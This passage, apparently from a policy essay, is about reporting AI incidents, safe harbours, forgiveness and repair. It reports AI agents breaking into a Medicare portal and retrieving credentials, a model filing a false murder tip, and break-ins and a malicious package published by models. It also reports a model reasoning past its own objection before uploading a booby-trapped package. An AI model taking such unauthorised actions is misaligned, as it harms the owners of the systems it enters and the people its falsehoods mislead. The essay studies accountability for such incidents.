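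Offering immunity can lead companies to confess when they fear that someone else will report them first. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, and every member knows that another may do so first. Nathan Miller (2009) fitted a model to 20 years of cartel cases and estimated that the policy raised the rate of detection by 62 per cent and cut the formation of new cartels by 59 per cent. These figures depend on his model, because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. AI breaches sometimes also involve several parties who could report them. Irregular, its customers and any employee who knew of the faulty test environment could each have reported it.

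The pilots' conditions, adapted for companies, would answer much of the objection.

| Condition for pilots | Equivalent for an AI company | Abuse it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| report within ten days of when the pilot knew or should have known | ten days from when a competent search would have found the breach | avoiding the deadline by not looking |
| the violation was inadvertent | no manager had ignored a known risk | repeating a faulty test and then claiming protection |
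| no violation in the past five years | no protection for a fault the company has already reported and not fixed | buying immunity for the same fault again |
| no accident or crime | no protection where outsiders have suffered serious harm | escaping a penalty for a disaster by filling in a form |
| the finding stands | the regulator publishes its finding, and the company still owes repairs and compensation | making victims pay for the company's candour |

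The Philadelphia tip shows why it matters when the deadline period starts. Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the tip, but 81 days after the model sent it. If the period started at discovery, the company would qualify with a day to spare. If it started when a competent search would have found the tip, Anthropic would have to show that a careful company could have missed it for ten weeks.

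Protection for companies should also depend on a complete report, a condition that matters less for a pilot reporting one short event. TinyFish describes a proposed reporting framework called SAFE, which lists nine categories of evidence that a company must preserve, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and human approvals. A regulator could require the company to hand over everything on such a list, and withdraw protection if the company knowingly left something out. US authorities have already penalised a self-driving car company for an incomplete account of a crash. An honest omission should not count against a company that corrects it quickly, as when Anthropic found a fourth break-in after disclosing three. For a voluntary scheme, IAPS suggests that developers pay a bond in advance and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith.

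None of these conditions helps if a company would rather stay silent and risk discovery. In a statement, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI says that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and calls for mandatory reporting with the power to investigate serious incidents. Such a duty would complement a safe harbour, as it did in the Danish law, which protected reports and punished failure to report. GovAI's idea of a pilot is sensible because nobody yet knows how AI companies would respond. Officials could compare the months before and after it began to see whether companies reported breaches sooner and whether outsiders still discovered as many of them first.

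Removing names from reports worked for pilots, but it would do little to protect AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, and a reader could often tell from the details which one had filed a report. Individual engineers are easier to keep anonymous because they have thousands of colleagues, and like pilots, they can lose their jobs over a report. Their protection should therefore be broader than their employer's. An engineer who promptly reports her own honest mistake should keep her job even if the company loses its safe harbour for ignoring her first warning.

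## Forgiveness in institutions

Forgiveness means giving up resentment, or a claim to punish, while still holding that someone did wrong. An engineer who keeps her job after reporting a mistake has escaped a penalty, but nobody has necessarily forgiven her. Her manager may still hold the mistake against her, or may think she did nothing wrong.

### Forgiving, excusing and condoning

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), the philosopher Peter Strawson treats forgiveness as half of an exchange. The person who asks for forgiveness admits that their action showed an attitude others could properly resent, and repudiates that attitude. The person who forgives accepts the repudiation and gives up the resentment.

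Hieronymi (2001), in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, lists three beliefs the forgiver has to keep: the act was a serious wrong, the wrongdoer can be expected to behave better, and the victim ought not to be treated that way. A person who gives up one of these beliefs may stop being angry, but has not forgiven. If the packer at the bicycle supplier says false complaints "happen all the time", he has decided the wrong was not serious. If he says nobody can expect better from that company, he has lowered his opinion of it.

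These three beliefs also made the victim angry, so it is hard to see how anyone could keep them and stop resenting the act. Hieronymi answers that a resentful victim is protesting against the claim, still implied by the past act, that the victim may be treated this way. By apologizing, the wrongdoer withdraws that claim, and the victim can then stop protesting without giving up any of the three beliefs.

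Several other responses also end a conflict. The examples in the table come from the bicycle shops, where someone in IT switched off the approval step.

| Response | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excusing | deciding that the person was not to blame | a confusing form misled the employee into switching off the step |
| Condoning | tolerating a wrong instead of objecting to it | managers know that the step is off and leave it off |
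| Pardoning | an authority cancels a penalty | the company withdraws a formal warning |
| Forgetting | the memory fades | everyone who knew about the case has left |
| Forgiving | giving up resentment of a wrong for which the person was to blame | the packer accepts the employee's apology |

Charles Griswold set stricter conditions in a 2007 book. According to Garcia's review, *Forgiveness* (2008), Griswold argued that wrongdoers qualify for forgiveness only if they repudiate the act, express regret, commit themselves to becoming better, understand the harm from the victim's side, and explain how they came to do it. Garcia objects that people can forgive wrongdoers who are unrepentant or dead, even if it would be better for the wrongdoer to repent. Garrard and McNaughton, in *In Defence of Unconditional Forgiveness*, go further and defend forgiving without conditions, partly on the ground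 that a forgiver can still blame and punish.

Garcia's objection is convincing as a point about what forgiveness is, but Griswold's list is still a good guide to what a company should offer the people it has harmed. The last item on the list is roughly what an incident report contains.

### Who is in a position to forgive

Many philosophers hold that only the victim can forgive, just as only a lender can cancel a debt. Others extend the power to people close to the victim. Fritz and Miller point out in *A Standing Asymmetry Between Blame and Forgiveness* that a person who lacks the standing to forgive cannot do so, though a person who has no business blaming someone can still blame them.

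The Philadelphia police could therefore forgive Anthropic for the time its model's invented murder tip might have wasted, but not on behalf of the dead person's family, for whom a false lead might have been much worse.

It is less clear whether an organisation can forgive. Griswold thinks it cannot, because a group cannot feel resentment as a group and so has none to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* describes the opposing view that a group with enough structure, such as a corporation or a committee, can hold beliefs and make commitments, and so can assess whether a wrongdoer is sincere and resolve to stop blaming and punishing. On this view, the brake supplier could forgive the bicycle shops by accepting their explanation and dropping its claim, whatever its employees feel.

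A regulator is usually not the victim, so when the FAA waives a pilot's penalty, its leniency is closer to a pardon than to forgiveness. Leniency can be wise, but it should not settle the claims of people who were harmed, because the regulator has no standing to forgive on their behalf.

### Does forgiveness need records?

The case for thinking that records make forgiveness possible has three premises and a conclusion:

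1. To forgive someone is to judge that they did wrong and to give up resentment or a claim to punish them.
2. That judgement depends on knowing what happened, who did it and in what circumstances.
3. Records supply this knowledge.
4. So records make forgiveness possible.

The second premise is too strong. People forgive hit-and-run drivers whose names they never learn, and parents forgive children without first establishing the facts. Some philosophers think a person can forgive someone who did nothing wrong, though others deny that this counts as forgiveness.

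Records at least help people to forgive the right person for the right thing. Suppose the supplier had no evidence about the brakes and told the packer that it forgave him for sending out cracked ones. He had packed them properly, so this forgiveness would insult him and leave the accusation on his file. With the shops' log, the supplier would see that it owed him a correction. The log would also show whether the IT employee should be excused or forgiven, since that depends on what the employee knew.

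Hieronymi's account suggests that records could also help victims forgive. She writes that when nothing else marks an act as wrong, the victim's resentment still does, so a victim who stops protesting may seem to accept what happened. She suggests, tentatively, that strong community support might allow a victim to forgive even without an apology. A published finding that the company was at fault could provide some of that support. A log alone could not, because it records what happened without any judgment that it was wrong.

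### When old records should expire

Records can also prevent people from moving on. In *Data Retention and the Panoptic Society* (2002), Jean-François Blanchette and Deborah Johnson argued that systems that keep data indefinitely eliminate the social forgetfulness that gives people a second chance. They pointed to bankruptcy, juvenile crime and credit reports, where the law limits what others may hold against a person.

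Viktor Mayer-Schönberger made a similar case in *Delete* (2009). One of his examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist who tried to drive into the United States in 2006. A border guard searched for his name online, found an article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s, and refused him entry. Mayer-Schönberger proposed that people give each file an expiry date when they save it, after which the computer would delete it.

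The law already limits the use of old records in several ways. US credit bureaus must remove most missed payments from reports after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. Many American states seal juvenile court records, which restricts who may open them without destroying them. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that Google had to stop linking to a 1998 newspaper notice about a Spanish man's debts in searches for his name, but the newspaper could keep the page online.

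Sealing names suits AI incidents better than deleting records, because other engineers can learn from a fault without knowing who caused it. A company could store employees' names apart from the technical account and seal the names two years after closing the case. An investigator could unseal a name if the same person were involved in a second serious breach. If a record is false, like the mark on the packer's file, the company should correct it at once instead of waiting for it to expire.

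The argument for a second chance is much weaker for companies than for people. An engineer who made a mistake at 25 may be a different person at 40, and one old entry on her record can keep her out of a job. A company's past breaches help customers and regulators judge whether it repairs its faults, so records of them should stay public much longer than an individual's.

Forgetting can also serve the people with the most to hide. After Franco's dictatorship, Spain's political parties avoided the question of blame through an informal "pact of forgetting". It helped them work together but left many families without official acknowledgement of what had happened to their relatives. Parliament did not pass a law recognising the victims until 2007.

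### Forgiveness in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theory offers a way to work out how much forgiveness an arrangement can sustain. Suppose the bicycle shops and the supplier trade every week. The shops can cooperate (C) by paying promptly or defect (D) by withholding payment, and the supplier can cooperate by sending good parts or defect by sending poor ones. The table gives the weekly payoffs, with the shops' payoff first.

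| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Shops cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Shops defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single week, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation to the 1 from mutual defection. If they trade indefinitely, they can protect cooperation by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move.

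Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. If the supplier accidentally sends one bad batch, the shops withhold payment the next week, the supplier retaliates the week after, and the two keep taking turns to defect. If either side occasionally does the opposite of what it intended, a mistake during this feud is as likely to restore mutual cooperation, because the side about to defect cooperates instead, as it is to cause mutual defection, because the side about to cooperate defects. A mistake during mutual cooperation or mutual defection starts the feud again.

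Each of these patterns lasts equally long on average, because any single mistake ends it. Every second pattern is a feud, so feuds take up half the time, and the other two patterns share the rest equally. During a feud, each side receives 5 and 0 in turn, or 2.5 on average. The long-run average is therefore:

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Two players who tossed a coin every week to decide whether to cooperate would do just as well on average. Making mistakes rarer does not raise this average in a very long game, because feuds start less often but last longer. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2023) describes an even worse case, in which mistakes only turn cooperation into defection. A second mistake then leaves both sides defecting forever.

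*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three remedies for noise: generosity, contrition, and a strategy called Pavlov that changes its move after a low payoff. A generous player follows tit-for-tat but randomly leaves some defections unpunished. If it forgave too often, the other player would start to defect on purpose.

The limit follows from the payoffs. Suppose the shops forgive a defection with probability *q*, and the supplier considers defecting once before it returns to cooperation. It gains 2 in the first week, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the second week, the shops retaliate with probability 1 − *q*, and the supplier then gets 0 instead of 3. Defecting does not pay as long as the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

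2 ≤ 3(1 − *q*), so *q* ≤ ⅓

If the supplier defected every week, it would average 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, which is at most 3 when *q* is at most ½. The first limit is stricter, so the shops can forgive at most one defection in three. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) give the same rate for generous tit-for-tat in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*.

When two shops are this generous, a feud has a one-in-three chance of ending each week, and fewer than 2 per cent of feuds last beyond ten weeks. If mistakes are rare, the average payoff is close to 3. The limit on forgiveness falls as the reward for defecting rises. If a lone defector received 5.5 instead of 5, the shops could forgive only one defection in six. Likewise, an institution can safely overlook fewer breaches when each one is more profitable.

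### Contrition and a shared record

Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of each player's standing. A player who defects without provocation falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. A player in good standing may punish one in bad standing without losing its own good standing. A contrite player who has defected by mistake therefore accepts one punishment without retaliating.

This works if both sides know what happened. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the strategy recovers quickly from a mistaken act but not from a mistaken perception. In the table, the shops' move comes first.

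| Week | The supplier defects by mistake | The shops wrongly believe that the supplier defected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | C, D | C, C |
| 3 | D, C | D, C |
| 4 | C, C | C, D |
| 5 | C, C | D, C |

In the middle column, the supplier knows that it deserved the punishment in week 3, and the quarrel ends. In the right-hand column, the shops think they are punishing a bad delivery, while the supplier thinks they have stopped paying for no reason. Each side believes it is right, so neither is contrite and the quarrel continues. The agent's false report of cracked brakes could cause this kind of misunderstanding.

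A record that both sides trust should help with this second problem. If the shops checked the delivery log in week 2, they would see that the brakes were sound and, as a result, they would not defect. Even if they checked only after defecting in week 3, they would learn that the supplier had not provoked them. They would then not answer its retaliation in week 4, and both sides would cooperate in week 5. The late check would let the shops treat their mistaken perception as a mistaken act, which contrition can repair. This step is an inference from the strategy's rules, as neither Wu and Axelrod nor Boerlijst and colleagues tested a shared log.

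Herrera and Kydd give the inference some support. They argue that theories of cooperation usually assume both players know the same history, and that contrite tit-for-tat gets stuck when they do not. But they draw a different practical lesson, because in their simulated tournaments, strategies that return to cooperation without demanding atonement did better than those that insist on it. One of these more forgiving strategies retaliates but stops after two rounds of mutual punishment. Such strategies can work without an agreed record.

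Herrera and Kydd also observe that opponents may agree on the facts but disagree about how to interpret them. The dispute between Meta and Irregular was partly about interpretation, so a shared log alone would not have settled it.

The game also leaves out people who have no move. The packer cannot retaliate against the bicycle shops, and most people whom an AI agent harms will never deal with its developer again. A company therefore loses little if they don't forgive it, so they need enforceable rights.

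Experiments with people are consistent with the theory. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that errors reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict tit-for-tat. A partner who gave back slightly more than they received largely prevented this loss of cooperation.

### Amnesty in South Africa

South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission exchanged leniency for information. Under a 1995 law, people who had committed crimes during the conflict over apartheid could apply for amnesty if they met these conditions:

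- The act had a political objective, and the applicant had not acted for personal gain or out of personal malice.
- It took place between March 1960 and May 1994.
- The applicant disclosed all the relevant facts.

More than 7,000 people applied, and the amnesty committee refused most of them, many because their crimes had no political objective. In 1999 it refused former policemen involved in the death of the activist Steve Biko in custody. It did not believe their account that he was injured by accident, and it found no political objective.

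Applicants for amnesty from South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission did not have to apologise, and victims did not have to forgive them. Amnesty was therefore a kind of pardon rather than forgiveness, although some victims did forgive, and many people remember the commission for that. Amnesty also took away victims' right to sue. Steve Biko's family and others challenged this, but the Constitutional Court upheld the law in 1996, partly because the truth might never have come out without amnesty.

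The bargain depended on a credible threat to prosecute those who stayed silent. Prosecutors brought very few such cases afterwards, and in 2025 the government set up an inquiry into whether officials had blocked them. People who had told the truth could conclude that they would not have been punished for staying silent.

An AI regulator could copy South Africa's practice of testing each account against other evidence, but not the loss of victims' claims. South Africa was closing a period of its history and faced a choice between a negotiated settlement and further violence. AI companies will keep running agents after each incident, and a company that expects another amnesty has less reason to prevent the next breach.

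### Graduated sanctions

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared pastures, forests or irrigation water. Those that had lasted for generations tended to use graduated sanctions, which start lenient and become harsher depending on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone cutting grass too early might demand only some sake. For serious offences, the village could cut off all contact with the offender.

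Ostrom explained that even a reliable person sometimes breaks a rule in an emergency. A small penalty reminds that person that the rule still applies and reassures everyone else that rule-breakers get caught, whereas a heavy one may cause lasting resentment. A village that remembers earlier offences can be lenient with those who seldom offend, whereas generous tit-for-tat forgives at random.

This required someone to watch for breaches, and the people who watched were either users of the resource or answerable to the users. The community also had to remember who had offended before, so a scheme of this kind cannot erase its records immediately, but it can let an offence lapse after some years without another.

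An AI company's first minor breach might require only an explanation and a repair. A second breach from the same fault could bring a fine, and after a third the company could lose permission to run tests with internet access. A regulator should count repetitions from when the company knew, or should have known, of the fault. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened before it recognised any of them, so they would count as one failure to notice an open connection, but a fifth through the same connection once it knew would be much worse.

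The first penalty should depend on the severity of the breach and be lenient only for minor breaches. The villagers Ostrom studied could survive one person's early harvest, but an AI agent's first breach might do enormous damage.

### Forgiving an engineer, a company or a model

The engineer is the easiest case because she can understand what she did, regret it and explain it to the people affected. Before anyone forgives her, they should check whether she needs it, because she has an excuse if a badly designed form misled her. If she did take a careless shortcut, the packer can forgive her only for the mark on his file, and her manager can forgive her only for the trouble she caused the company.

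A company can do most of what Strawson asks of someone who seeks forgiveness. It can admit that its conduct showed too little regard for others, repudiate that conduct, and change its practices. Hugging Face could forgive OpenAI for the July attack in this sense, but not on behalf of people whose login details the attack exposed on other platforms.

Forgiving a model is much harder to make sense of, because developers manage and train models. Strawson contrasts our ordinary attitudes towards people we deal with, such as gratitude and resentment, with an "objective attitude", which treats someone as a thing to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". He says a purely objective attitude leaves no room for forgiveness.

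Hieronymi holds that we resent actions and not accidents because an action reveals how the person who did it values other people. On this view, it makes sense to resent an AI agent's harmful act only if the model has values in this sense and the act reveals them. Bennett writes in *Accountability (II)* that a person is accountable for an act only if they could have decided against it and that decision would have stopped them from doing it.

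Those who consider a model a fit object of forgiveness could reply that some of this is already present. Claude Mythos 5 wrote down an objection to uploading its booby-trapped package, then argued against the objection and went ahead. From the outside, it looks like the model considered the interests of others and set them aside. It went ahead in only some of Anthropic's reruns, so a different outcome was possible. Strawson also allows that the objective attitude and the ordinary ones can coexist.

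The reruns are weaker evidence than they seem. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so a different outcome may be due only to chance. Bennett's condition requires a capacity to decide, which randomness does not provide. The written reasoning is also weak evidence of values.

The biggest obstacle to forgiving a model at present is its apology. To forgive, in Strawson's sense, is to accept the wrongdoer's repudiation of the wrong, and a model will write a repudiation whenever someone asks. Mythos 5's answers about the harm it might have done varied with the wording of the question, and a victim has little reason to accept an apology that varies in the same way. Forgiving the model could also distract the victim from the company, which can apologise and pay. The case against forgiving models is stronger for now, though a future system whose commitments stayed consistent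 across situations would weaken it.

A company can decide what to do with a model without settling this question, because forgiving is separate from repairing and trusting. Hieronymi notes that a victim can accept a sincere apology and still not trust the wrongdoer in similar matters. Trust is also possible without forgiveness, since a bank may lend to someone it has never forgiven.

| Decision | What it depends on | Who makes it |
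|---|---|---|
| Forgiving | whether there was a wrong, and whether the victim is ready to give up resentment | the victim |
| Retraining | which behaviour the developer needs to change | the developer |
| Restoring permissions | how likely another breach is, and how much harm it could do | the operator, or a regulator where the law requires approval |

After the false complaint, the bicycle shops should not let their agent claim refunds again until it has passed tests on deliveries where nothing was wrong. If it passes, they might let it draft claims for a manager to approve, and later send small ones alone. The packer's feelings about the agent should not affect these steps, and a fluent apology from the agent should not speed them up.

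Records of a model's failures do not need to be sealed or erased. No evidence so far suggests that an old entry harms a model as it can harm an engineer looking for work, and the next developer to see the same behaviour will want to read it. The records should also be kept with later versions of the model, because a retrained model may stop showing a fault in tests but still show it elsewhere.

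## Repair after harm

Repair covers both what a company does for the people it has harmed and what it does to the system that failed. Keeping the bicycle shops' agent away from refunds until it passes new tests will protect the next supplier, but it will not remove the mark from the packer's file.

### Repairing relations and repairing systems

In *Moral Repair* (2006), the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker describes moral repair as moving from the loss and damage a wrong causes to regaining some stability in moral relations. These relations depend on shared standards, on trust that others will keep to them, and on hope that the trust is worthwhile. A wrong can damage all three even if the material loss is small. The shops could return the refund within a day, but the packer would still know that his employer had believed a customer's email over him.

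Walker holds the community as well as the wrongdoer responsible for repair. The wrongdoer should accept responsibility and make amends. Other people should confirm that the act was wrong, because a victim whose complaint is met with indifference may feel abandoned by everyone who was supposed to uphold the same standards. Although the supplier's managers did not invent the complaint, they disciplined the packer over it, so they should clear his file and tell the colleagues who heard about the complaint that it was false.

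Pak-Hang Wong and Gernot Rieder apply Walker's idea to algorithms in *After Harm* (2025). They argue that research on algorithmic harm concentrates on prevention and neglects what people need after harm occurs. Correcting an algorithm does not by itself meet the needs of people the old version hurt.

A company can promise to fix an AI system but fail to properly compensate the person it harmed. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's rules did not allow this. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and promised to update it, but offered him only a C$200 voucher. In 2024, a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. A company can also compensate one victim without fixing the fault, which could then harm others.

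In the bicycle case, the two kinds of work look like this:

| | For the supplier and the packer | For the system |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | tell them who sent the complaint and why | find out why the agent invented the damage |
| Correct | return the refund and clear the packer's file | restore the approval step |
| Check | ask the packer whether everyone who saw the mark knows it was false | test the agent on deliveries where nothing was wrong |

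### What followed 1,060 incidents

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) made the largest count of what happens after AI harm. They used all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public, volunteer-run collection of AI incidents and controversies. To build a list of possible responses, they identified 671 cases in which somebody had done more than talk and studied a random sample of 200. Another 20 cases produced no new type of response.

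The study then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to read the summary and linked articles for every incident and mark which responses occurred and who made them. On 200 cases that people had also coded, the model was right about the response 87 per cent of the time and about who made it 79 per cent. The study sorts the responses under four goals.

| Goal | Share of incidents | Responses counted |
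|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 54% | statement by the party responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution | 47% | investigation (34%), start of legal action (17%) |
| Remedy | 25% | removal of content or product recall (11%), punishment (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 20% | design change (11%), change of law or policy (7%), end of a product or feature (4%) |

AI companies made statements in 489 cases and paid compensation in 53. People who were harmed appeared mainly as complainants and plaintiffs, and almost never helped design the remedy.

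The figure for acknowledgment is too high because it includes denials. After a crash involving its driving software, Tesla released the car's logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. The study counts this as a statement by the party responsible, though hardly anyone would call it acknowledgment in Walker's sense. The case also shows that a company can use a record to resist a claim as easily as to explain a failure.

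The totals for remedy and reform depend on how one groups the responses. An earlier version of the paper by Xiao and colleagues gave 15 per cent for remedy and 28 per cent for reform, probably because it counted recalls as reform. The counts for the rarest responses are the least certain. If the model wrongly marked compensation in only 3 per cent of the cases that had none, about 30 of the 65 cases it marked would be mistakes.

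A collection built from news reports misses harm that nobody noticed and repairs that were never made public, such as private settlements and unannounced changes within a company. Many lawsuits were still running when the study ended, so some may have led to payments later. The true rate of compensation could therefore be higher than 6 per cent among reported incidents and lower among all incidents. The gap between 489 statements and 53 payments is too large for coding errors to explain, though private settlements could account for some of it.

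### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 in US time, which was early on 19 June in Australia. The portal held statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent was looking for figures on spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response to the break-in from almost 100 pages of messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

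The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to search its past test and training runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the breach internally. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public reports security flaws. The agency's staff opened the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact "low", and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

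After OpenAI documented the breach, the vulnerable portal stayed online for another 34 days, during which anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. OpenAI was silent for 29 of those days, and the agency's handling of the email took the other five.

The email also misled its readers about credentials, meaning passwords or access keys. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, and officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI's public apology said that the model had retrieved credentials, as The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, or someone may have written the email carelessly. Either way, an agency that believes nobody has taken its passwords has less reason to change them. A first notice should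 therefore separate what the sender has checked from what it has not, and the sender should correct it as soon as the evidence changes.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the break-in and the company's response to it: "We also should have handled our response better." On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee. He said OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

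This was a good apology by corporate standards. It named two failures and did not blame the model. But it came after the prime minister had disclosed the breach, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to regain Australia's goodwill. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* notes that the company is involved in building a huge data centre near Sydney. An apology made from mixed motives can still have value, but those motives are a reason to judge it by what the company does next.

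OpenAI's commitments differ in how easily outsiders can check them.

| Commitment | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| notify affected parties of breaches immediately | compare the dates of detection and notice in the next case |
| review tests back to November 2025 | see whether OpenAI publishes what it searched and what it found |
| tighten network restrictions and monitoring | ask an independent auditor to test them |
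| set up an Australian task force with independent experts | see who sits on it and whether OpenAI adopts its advice |
| support the affected agencies and fund cyber defences | ask the agencies what they received |

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that some of the funding will come as credits from an OpenAI fund called Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. If agencies can spend the credits only on OpenAI's services, the company's victim must do business with it to use that part of the compensation. Paying for the agency's forensic investigation would be a more direct remedy.

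The agency had to consider who else to tell, because a government agency holds data on behalf of the public. Its security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to disclose anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. The portal's vulnerability was a reason for a short silence, but that reason was much weaker once the agency had taken the portal offline.

### The false murder tip

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide while making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out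 submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

The table puts the two cases side by side, using Australian dates for the Medicare portal.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company detects it | by 12 August | 28 September |
| Time to detection | at most 54 days | 72 days |
| Company notifies the victim | 10 September | 7 October |
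| From detection to notice | at least 29 days | 9 days |
| Public learns of it | 24 September | 9 October |

The total for the portal is 83 days, or 84 counting from the American date. Anthropic took longer to detect its breach but reported it much faster. A company can miss a breach because it lacks a good way to search billions of runs. Once it has found one, it only has to decide to report it and know whom to call, so a delay in reporting is harder to excuse than a delay in detection.

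Anthropic's notice led to a meeting with the police the next day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the company also added another validation step to future tests.

Anthropic said that this and similar incidents had "minimal real-world impact". Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* reports that the police agreed their spam filter had limited the effect, but objected to a machine posing as someone who knew about a killing. Both sides can be right, because an incident can do little damage and still breach the trust on which a public tip line depends. Walker thinks repair has to restore that trust.

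The murder victim's family also has a claim to an explanation. The police did not say publicly which murder the tip concerned. This may protect the family from reporters, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether anyone informed the family.

In both cases, records on both sides made repair possible once people checked them. Anthropic's transcript preserved the exact text of the tip, and the police found the same submission on their website and the email in a spam folder, so they could confirm that no detective had acted on it. Services Australia searched its own logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. Until then, the records had existed for weeks without anyone acting on them. The police could not tell from their website that software had written the tip, and the companies had not searched their transcripts for breaches of this kind.

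### Disclosure and compensation in hospitals

Hospitals have more experience of telling people about harm they might not have discovered alone. For a long time, their lawyers usually advised them to say little and wait for a claim. The University of Michigan's hospitals changed course in 2001 and had fully adopted a new approach by 2003. Its steps were:

1. Staff or patients report an injury, and the hospital investigates without waiting for a lawsuit.
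2. Clinicians, including outside experts where necessary, judge whether the care was reasonable.
3. The hospital tells the patient what it found, whatever the answer.
4. If unreasonable care caused the injury, the hospital apologises and offers compensation. If the care was reasonable, it explains why and defends itself if the patient sues.
5. The hospital uses the findings to make care safer.

Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared claims before and after the change in a study published in 2010, covering the years 1995 to 2007.

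| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Lawsuits fell by about 65 per cent, and the hospitals' liability costs by about 59 per cent. At these hospitals, honesty at least did not bring the surge in claims that people had feared.

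The study could not show how much of the fall was due to the programme, because it had no comparison group and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the period. The hospitals insured themselves and employed their doctors, so one organisation could decide to apologise and pay. State law also requires patients to give about six months' notice before suing, which leaves time for the two sides to talk.

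A later study, published by Kachalia and colleagues in 2018, had a stronger design because it compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted such programmes with similar hospitals that had not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs were better at some of the four, most other measures showed no significant difference, and none of the four did worse. This suggests that hospitals can afford candour, but not that others should expect Michigan's savings. Four hospitals are a small sample, and those that volunteer for such a programme may already be better at talking to patients.

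The people who judge the care usually work for the hospital, which has an interest in finding it reasonable. Michelle Mello and colleagues (2017) found that 91 per cent of the events in the Massachusetts programmes did not qualify for compensation. That may be correct, since many patients suffer complications after good care, but a patient cannot easily tell. In interviews that Jennifer Moore, Marie Bismark and Mello published the same year, 35 of 40 people who had been through such a programme thought that lawyers for the patients had been useful.

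The interviews also showed that the two kinds of repair are connected. A technical fix can be part of an apology if someone tells the victim about it. Patients and families strongly wanted to know what the hospital had done to prevent a recurrence, but 24 of 30 said they had heard nothing about it.

An AI company could follow the Michigan steps, but it should not measure success by how many lawsuits it faces. Patients know which hospital treated them, but an organisation may not know that an AI model broke into its systems, and then it cannot sue. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing before the company told them. A company that kept every breach secret might therefore face few lawsuits. It would be better to measure how quickly the company notifies victims after detecting a breach, and what share of known victims receive an explanation and an offer.

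Some victims are also hard to find. A malicious software package that one of Anthropic's models published ran on 15 systems, and download records may show little more than IP addresses. Unlike a hospital, which can telephone its patient, an AI company would sometimes have to publish a general notice and ask the package registry to pass on a warning.

### Laws that protect apologies

Many doctors avoid apologising because they expect the apology to be used against them in court. About 40 US states have passed apology laws, which stop patients from using certain apologies as evidence. Nearly all of these laws protect expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened", but only a few protect admissions of fault, such as "I gave you the wrong drug".

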